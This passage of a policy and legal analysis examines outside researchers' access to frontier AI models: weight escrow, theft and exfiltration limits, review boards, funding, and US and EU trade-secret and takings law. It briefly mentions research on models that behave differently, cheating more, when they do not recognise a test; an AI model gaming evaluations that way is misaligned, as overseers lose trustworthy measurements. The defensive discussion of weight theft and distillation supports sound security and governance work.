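Models go out of date quickly too. At the 2026 median of 49 days between a leading developer's major releases, one company would make seven or eight deposits a year. If the escrow holder took two months to get each one working, it would always be behind. This delay matters less for research on retired models, which are also less attractive to steal. An archive of them would let researchers repeat old experiments and see whether evaluation awareness had grown from one version to the next. After a serious incident, investigators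 could also examine the exact version involved.

The most serious objection to escrow is that the weights could be stolen. The federal bills that would let the government hold several companies' weights carry the same risk. Encryption protects the weights only while the model is idle, unless the escrow holder also uses an enclave. The developer could keep part of the decryption key so that nobody could start the model without its consent, but it could then stop the research by withholding that part.

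A sensible compromise might be to leave the deposit in the developer's own data centre, on a machine that the escrow holder controls. The developer could still cut the power, but not secretly. The weights would not have to move to a less secure building, though the machine would still need protection from outside attackers.

#### Whether any law requires it

No enacted law is known to require developers to put model weights in escrow. The AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not. The European Commission can demand weights when it evaluates a particular model, but developers do not have to deposit them in advance. The Secure AI Act comes closer, because weights would go to the NSA before release, but it is only a bill and would give outside researchers no right to use the copy.

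### How long it would take to copy the weights

A facility can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves it. Suppose the trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and sits on a closed network whose only outgoing channel carries at most 1 gigabyte a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to copy the model. Guards would have plenty of time to notice, and the model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete.

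The limit has to apply to the whole facility. If ten researchers each had a separate allowance of 1 gigabyte a day, together they could remove the model in 200 days. A thief could also compress the weights from sixteen bits per parameter to four, probably with some loss of quality. They would then fill 500 gigabytes and take 500 days to copy at 1 gigabyte a day. The limit only slows theft through that channel, and does not stop a technician from walking out with the disks or an intruder from finding another connection.

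Some secrets are also much smaller than the weights, so someone could extract them on the first day. A description of how the developer trained the model might fit into a few megabytes, and instructions for making a weapon into a few kilobytes.

A thief can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and it is one reason Hurel and colleagues see some risk of theft even when outsiders can only send queries. The daily limit of 1 gigabyte would leave room for a very large collection of answers, about 250 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at roughly four bytes each. The facility would also have to limit the number of queries or check what researchers were taking away.

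The limit would also affect honest research. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,000 two-byte values for every token, the activations for a single token take up 3.2 megabytes. The university team could take out the activations for only about 310 tokens a day, less than a page of text, so it would have to do its analysis inside the facility and take out only the results. This is workable as long as the facility gives the team enough computing power and lets it install its own software.

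### Who gets a place

All of these designs would have limited capacity, so someone would have to choose between applicants. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers suspected OpenAI of favouring people with contacts inside the company. Being refused a place in a facility would matter more than being refused $1,000 in credits, because there would be far fewer places and a rejected team could not buy the same access elsewhere.

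Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to more trusted researchers, and shallower access to many more people. At every level, researchers would get only what their project required. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, also consider sorting applicants into groups with different permissions. It is reasonable to require trust before letting researchers handle activations, but a developer might also come to trust researchers because they have never embarrassed it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether that is the reason.

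Review boards could take some of the decision about access away from the developer. Percy Liang and colleagues proposed a "Foundation Models Review Board" in 2022, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. A developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would submit proposals explaining what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would review each proposal and make a recommendation. The developer would still make the final decision, though the board could embarrass it for rejecting a good proposal.

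Bucknall and Trager propose that a board weigh the costs and benefits of each project independently of the firm's own research. That would stop a company's scientists from blocking a rival's study, but it would not necessarily make the board independent of the company. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a programme with an independent mediator, which is the safer choice for an access duty. The developer could tell an independent board about a security risk, and the board would decide whether it justified a refusal.

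An independent board might still favour people it knew. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that structured access could entrench inequalities between researchers. A famous university can write a better security plan than a small one, and its researchers have more former colleagues on boards.

Since 2018, the scientists who allocate time on the Hubble Space Telescope have judged proposals without knowing who wrote them, and have looked at the team's qualifications only after ranking the ideas. An AI review board could do the same and leave the security check until last. It could also draw lots among proposals that were about equally good, to make favouritism harder. If it published its refusals with reasons, outsiders could see whether a company's critics were refused more often than its supporters.

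The university team's proposal should do well under such rules. Its question is precise, the team knows how many runs it needs, and the answer would affect how far anyone could rely on other safety tests. It would do less well if the board gave priority to immediate dangers such as biological weapons. A board could reserve some places for research on methods, which rarely looks urgent even though the quality of urgent tests often depends on it.

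### Who pays

Someone has to pay for the computing power, the staff who supervise visits and the engineers who keep an old model running. Bucknall and Trager expect these costs to deter developers if outside research brings them no benefit. If the researchers paid, only well-funded groups could take part. If the developer paid for each project directly, it would have a reason to prefer cheaper projects and could be more generous to teams it liked.

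*Frontier AI Auditing* identifies a similar problem with auditors paid by the company they audit. It calls for other payment models, disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Academic researchers may not receive a fee, but a gift of scarce computing power can influence them in a similar way.

A levy would weaken that influence. Large developers would pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and the review board would spend it without telling them in advance which projects it had chosen. Running ten models of a trillion parameters each, with 32 chips per model, would cost about $8.4 million a year at the assumed rental price. That is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Staff and security would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot, but the largest developers could afford it.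 The facility could charge commercial users and admit universities free.

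## Trade secrets and the limits on compelled access

If a law required a developer to let researchers study its model, the developer could challenge the law in court. In the United States, it would argue that closely guarded weights are trade secrets and that trade secrets are property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and the same rule applies to the states. The leading cases are about pesticides, cigarettes, raisins and farmland, not AI models, but they give a fair idea of which access duties courts would uphold.

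### Pesticide data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects. In 1978 Congress let the EPA use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, and release most health, safety and environmental data to the public. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data, sued.

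In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the data Monsanto had submitted to the government were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. Revealing a trade secret destroys that property, but the government did not have to pay for every disclosure. Whether it did depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected under the law in force when it submitted each set of data.

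| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law then said | Was using or disclosing it a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could disclose safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, if the EPA broke this promise and Monsanto was not adequately paid |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data, and could eventually use it to assess other companies' products | No |

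For the last period, the Court reasoned that Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell. If it valued a secret more than its American sales, it could choose to sell the product only abroad. The conditions had to be "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest", which is an easy test to meet.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the first period. A criminal statute already prohibited officials from revealing trade secrets without authority, so she thought Monsanto had good reason to expect confidentiality. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, because internal use would leave Monsanto's position in foreign markets intact.

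The decision would help the university team publish its results. The Supreme Court said that a company has no claim if customers stop buying its product because published data reveal harmful side effects. By the same reasoning, the team could report that a model cheats more when it does not recognise a test, even if the developer lost sales. Publishing activations that helped a rival copy the model would be much riskier. The Court also said that disclosure can be a check on the EPA's decisions. This is one of the main arguments for letting outsiders examine models that an agency has already reviewed.

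A state that may want researchers to see developers' incident reports should say so before developers file them. California, for example, now exempts these reports from its public records law. If it later let researchers see reports it had already received, developers could argue that it had broken a promise like the EPA's in the middle period.

### Cigarette ingredients

A decision about tobacco is more favourable to secrecy. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish a list if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's recipes through chemical analysis. A published list would have made copying much easier, so they sued.

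In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law by two votes to one. Judge Juan Torruella weighed three factors that courts apply to most regulations: the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. He found that the law would destroy secrets behind brands worth billions of dollars, and that the state had shown only that the law might improve health.

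Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but favoured a stricter rule. According to Torruella, Selya thought disclosure was a taking whenever the owner reasonably expected secrecy. Holland & Knight (2004) notes that Judge Kermit Lipez, who dissented, accepted the same three-part test as Torruella. Two of the three judges therefore supported balancing but disagreed about the outcome.

Massachusetts argued that the companies could avoid the law by not selling in the state. Torruella replied that permission to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit like a pesticide registration, which came with a period of exclusive use. That reasoning is a problem for any American law that makes access a condition of selling a model, because developers do not currently need a licence to sell one.

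But the First Circuit judge objected to publication. He noted that the companies had never challenged a Texas law under which they filed similar lists and the state kept trade secrets confidential. He thought a similar law might have served Massachusetts's purposes too. His reasoning therefore does little to protect a developer that has to show its model to people who must keep its secrets.

### Raisins and the right of entry

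The Supreme Court has since limited what governments can demand as a condition of doing business. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Court held in 2015 that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. It also held that the government could not make growers give up some of their raisins as a condition of selling the rest across state lines.

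The government had relied on the Monsanto decision. Chief Justice John Roberts answered, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Justia Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015) explains that the earlier cases differed because they concerned permission for activities that would otherwise be hazardous.

An access duty would be legally safer if it covered only models that could do serious harm. A developer that had warned that its model could help attackers break into networks would struggle to argue that the model was as harmless as the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The developer of a small model that sorts holiday photographs would have a stronger argument.

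The later case, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, according to AK Land Law. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a taking. The Court did not weigh the three factors Torruella had used, because the state had granted a right to enter private land.

Roberts wrote that the right of entry was unrelated to any benefit the farms received or any danger to the public (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules California farms can keep union organizers off private land*, 2021). *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (Sachs, 2022) concludes that governments can still require access in exchange for a benefit or to avoid a public risk.

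OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* sets out the test for requiring access in exchange for a benefit. The condition must have an "essential nexus" with the purpose of the regulation and "rough proportionality" to it. For example, a city can require kitchen inspections as a condition of a restaurant licence, but it could not require the owner to hand over a holiday home.

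The majority expected most health and safety inspections to survive. Justice Stephen Breyer was less sure and gave examples ranging from food products to preschools, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. It is also unclear how far the decision applies to remote access. Researchers who work at the developer's data centre enter its property much as the organisers did, but those who send queries through a research interface do not.

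### Agencies, auditors and researchers

The table applies the four decisions to the people who might get access.

| Decision | Government agency | Outside auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monsanto* | Safe if the law states in advance what the agency may do with the information | Also safe on that condition | Free to publish findings about harm, but not secrets that help rivals |
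| *Reilly* | Safe if the agency keeps the secret | Safe if the auditor keeps the secret | Risky if the researcher may publish the secret |
| *Horne* | Safe for an inspection, riskier if the agency keeps a copy of the weights | Safe if the auditor takes no copy | Safe if the researcher takes no copy |
| *Cedar Point* | Probably a safety inspection | Probably the same, if the audit checks a safety rule | Uncertain, and stronger if the project addresses a public risk |

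Agencies are in the strongest position to compel access, because courts are used to government inspectors and Congress can punish officials who leak what they see. The Secure AI Act would go further than an inspection, because the National Security Agency would receive the model weights. A developer could compare this to the requirement that growers hand over raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. The government could reply that the developer keeps its own copy of the weights, which would lose little value if the agency kept them secret.

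A private auditor can do the same job under similar restrictions. The pesticide law's criminal penalties for leaks covered government contractors as well as employees. The law also barred the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the consent of the company that submitted it. An AI law could impose both rules on auditors and researchers.

Under *Cedar Point*, independent researchers are in the weakest position, because a court might liken them to union organisers, who enter for their own purposes. The best answer to that comparison would be for a public body to approve the project as a study of a particular safety risk. An American access duty would therefore be easier to defend with a restriction like the Digital Services Act's limit to systemic risks.

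According to the Supreme Court, an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. A researcher who signs an enforceable confidentiality agreement has that obligation, so showing them the model's activations need not cause the developer to lose its trade secret.

### The free speech objection

Developers can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Under the strictest test, the government needs a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Courts apply an intermediate test to much commercial speech and a more relaxed one to some rules that require companies to give customers plain facts about a product.

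xAI has raised both objections against California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. The company sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A day later it published a limited summary anyway.

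On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

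The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed this ruling. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force during the appeal. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

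A brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) urges the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed test to laws that produce accurate information about commercial products. If the court agrees, states will have more freedom to require disclosure. If it applies the strictest test, many such laws will be at risk of being struck down. However, the appeal concerns only temporary relief.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) expects the property claim to be hard to win, because a developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh also thinks the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk are safer from this kind of challenge, since they exempt trade secrets and deal with much greater dangers.

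The compelled-speech objection is weaker against a duty to provide access than against a duty to publish, because a developer can open a research interface without saying anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, reasoning that the law regulated conduct rather than speech. A developer might reply that having to provide an unfiltered model would force it to produce speech it rejects, but this is not very convincing when the only audience is a researcher who asked for the output and knows why the filters are off.

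### European law

European courts give more weight to whether a burden is proportionate than to whether it counts as a taking. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects companies against theft and breach of confidence, but Article 1 preserves EU and national rules that require companies, for reasons of public interest, to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. Article 3 makes it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it.

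A vetted researcher who receives confidential data under the Digital Services Act can rely on that law as a defence against a trade secret claim, within the limits of the approved request. Article 3 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive also generally allows people to learn a secret by observing or testing a publicly available product, which helps researchers who study a model from its outputs. But the Directive creates no right of access, so researchers need another law to compel access to a model's internals.

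Any such law must also respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property. Article 17 requires fair compensation when someone is deprived of their possessions, but allows the law to regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. Under Article 52, limits on Charter rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate.

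In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld an access duty under these rules. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria, but EU law required it to let the public broadcaster ORF use its signal for short news reports. ORF had to pay only the extra cost of providing access, which was zero. The Court held that the public's interest in news justified this limit on Sky's business. The duty was narrow, because ORF could show only brief extracts in news programmes. A developer would lose more if its weights leaked than Sky lost from the extracts, so the decision supports supervised access better than a right to take copies.

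In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the firm behind the check claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that the firm had to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would then balance the competing interests. The same rule would be useful for model access, because a developer could not avoid review simply by claiming secrecy.

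### Why exemptions are easier to defend

Liability exemptions raise fewer trade secret problems than access duties because they do not make a developer reveal anything. In Hohfeld's terms, an exemption removes some of the developer's claims against researchers, while an access duty removes its privilege of refusing them access. A company that keeps its model weights on a secure server can still keep them secret if the law bars it from suing researchers for the prompts they write.

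Trade secret law already contains exemptions of this kind, including one for reverse engineering. Since 2016, US federal law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

An exemption that excused researchers who stole weights or broke a confidentiality agreement would still go too far. It would help destroy the trade secret and invite a claim like Monsanto's. Developers might also object if a new law cancelled their existing contracts, because the Takings Clause protects valid contracts too. A legislature could mostly avoid this objection by applying the exemption only to future terms of service.

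A rule against closing researchers' accounts is harder to classify because it makes the developer keep serving someone. A helpful precedent is *PruneYard* (1980), in which the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures. In *Cedar Point*, the Court distinguished that case because the shopping centre, unlike the farm, was open to the public. A chatbot that anyone can use is more like the shopping centre, and an unreleased model is more like the farm.

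Liability exemptions are easier to defend because they require the developer to give up so little, but for the same reason they would not help the university team get access to the model's activations.

### Access as a condition of sale

Supporters of an access duty can try to avoid the constitutional problem by making access a condition of selling a model. Approved researchers could not work for a competitor, would have to keep the model's internals confidential, and could publish only their findings. Supporters can then argue that the developer gives up little and can choose not to sell.

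*Monsanto* supports this argument, since even publication was lawful when the company knew the terms in advance. *Reilly* and *Horne* make the argument harder to sustain, because under both, an ordinary right to sell is not a benefit that the government can trade for property. A new licence requirement might not solve the problem, because in a case Torruella cited, a landowner needed permission to build and the Supreme Court still refused to treat that permission as such a benefit. The danger of the product is therefore a better justification than a licence requirement.

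Advance notice does not by itself make an access duty valid either. Torruella argued that an unconstitutional rule does not become valid just because it has been in force for years. Still, developers have a weaker complaint about secrets they create after a law has set out what access they must give. Hattingh similarly argues for acting now, while industry expectations are still forming. The argument from notice is much weaker for models released before the law, because their developers can no longer refuse the access terms by choosing not to release them.

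A duty to give researchers access would probably survive a legal challenge if it covered only dangerous models, required each project to address a safety risk, let the developer keep the weights on its own machines, and had a regulator settle disputes about confidentiality. A duty to place weights in escrow with a third party would be harder to defend, though secure hardware would help. A right for any academic to download the weights would probably fail unless developers were compensated, and no legislature would want to pay that compensation.

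Even if a court found that compelled access was a taking, that finding would not necessarily block the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company could not stop a federal programme if the company could sue for compensation afterwards. If access were supervised and nothing leaked, compensation might cover little more than computing time and staff costs. The CREATES Act makes generic drug makers pay for their samples, and an AI law could similarly require payment to developers for access. State laws carry more risk, because the First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law instead of ordering the state to pay.

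A condition of sale also doesn't cover products that are never sold in the country. Monsanto could avoid disclosure by selling only abroad, and an AI developer could avoid it by using a model only inside the company. Leading laboratories already have stronger models that they have not released, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. To require access to those models, a legislature would have to regulate their development or internal use and justify access by the danger to the public, without offering the right to sell in return.
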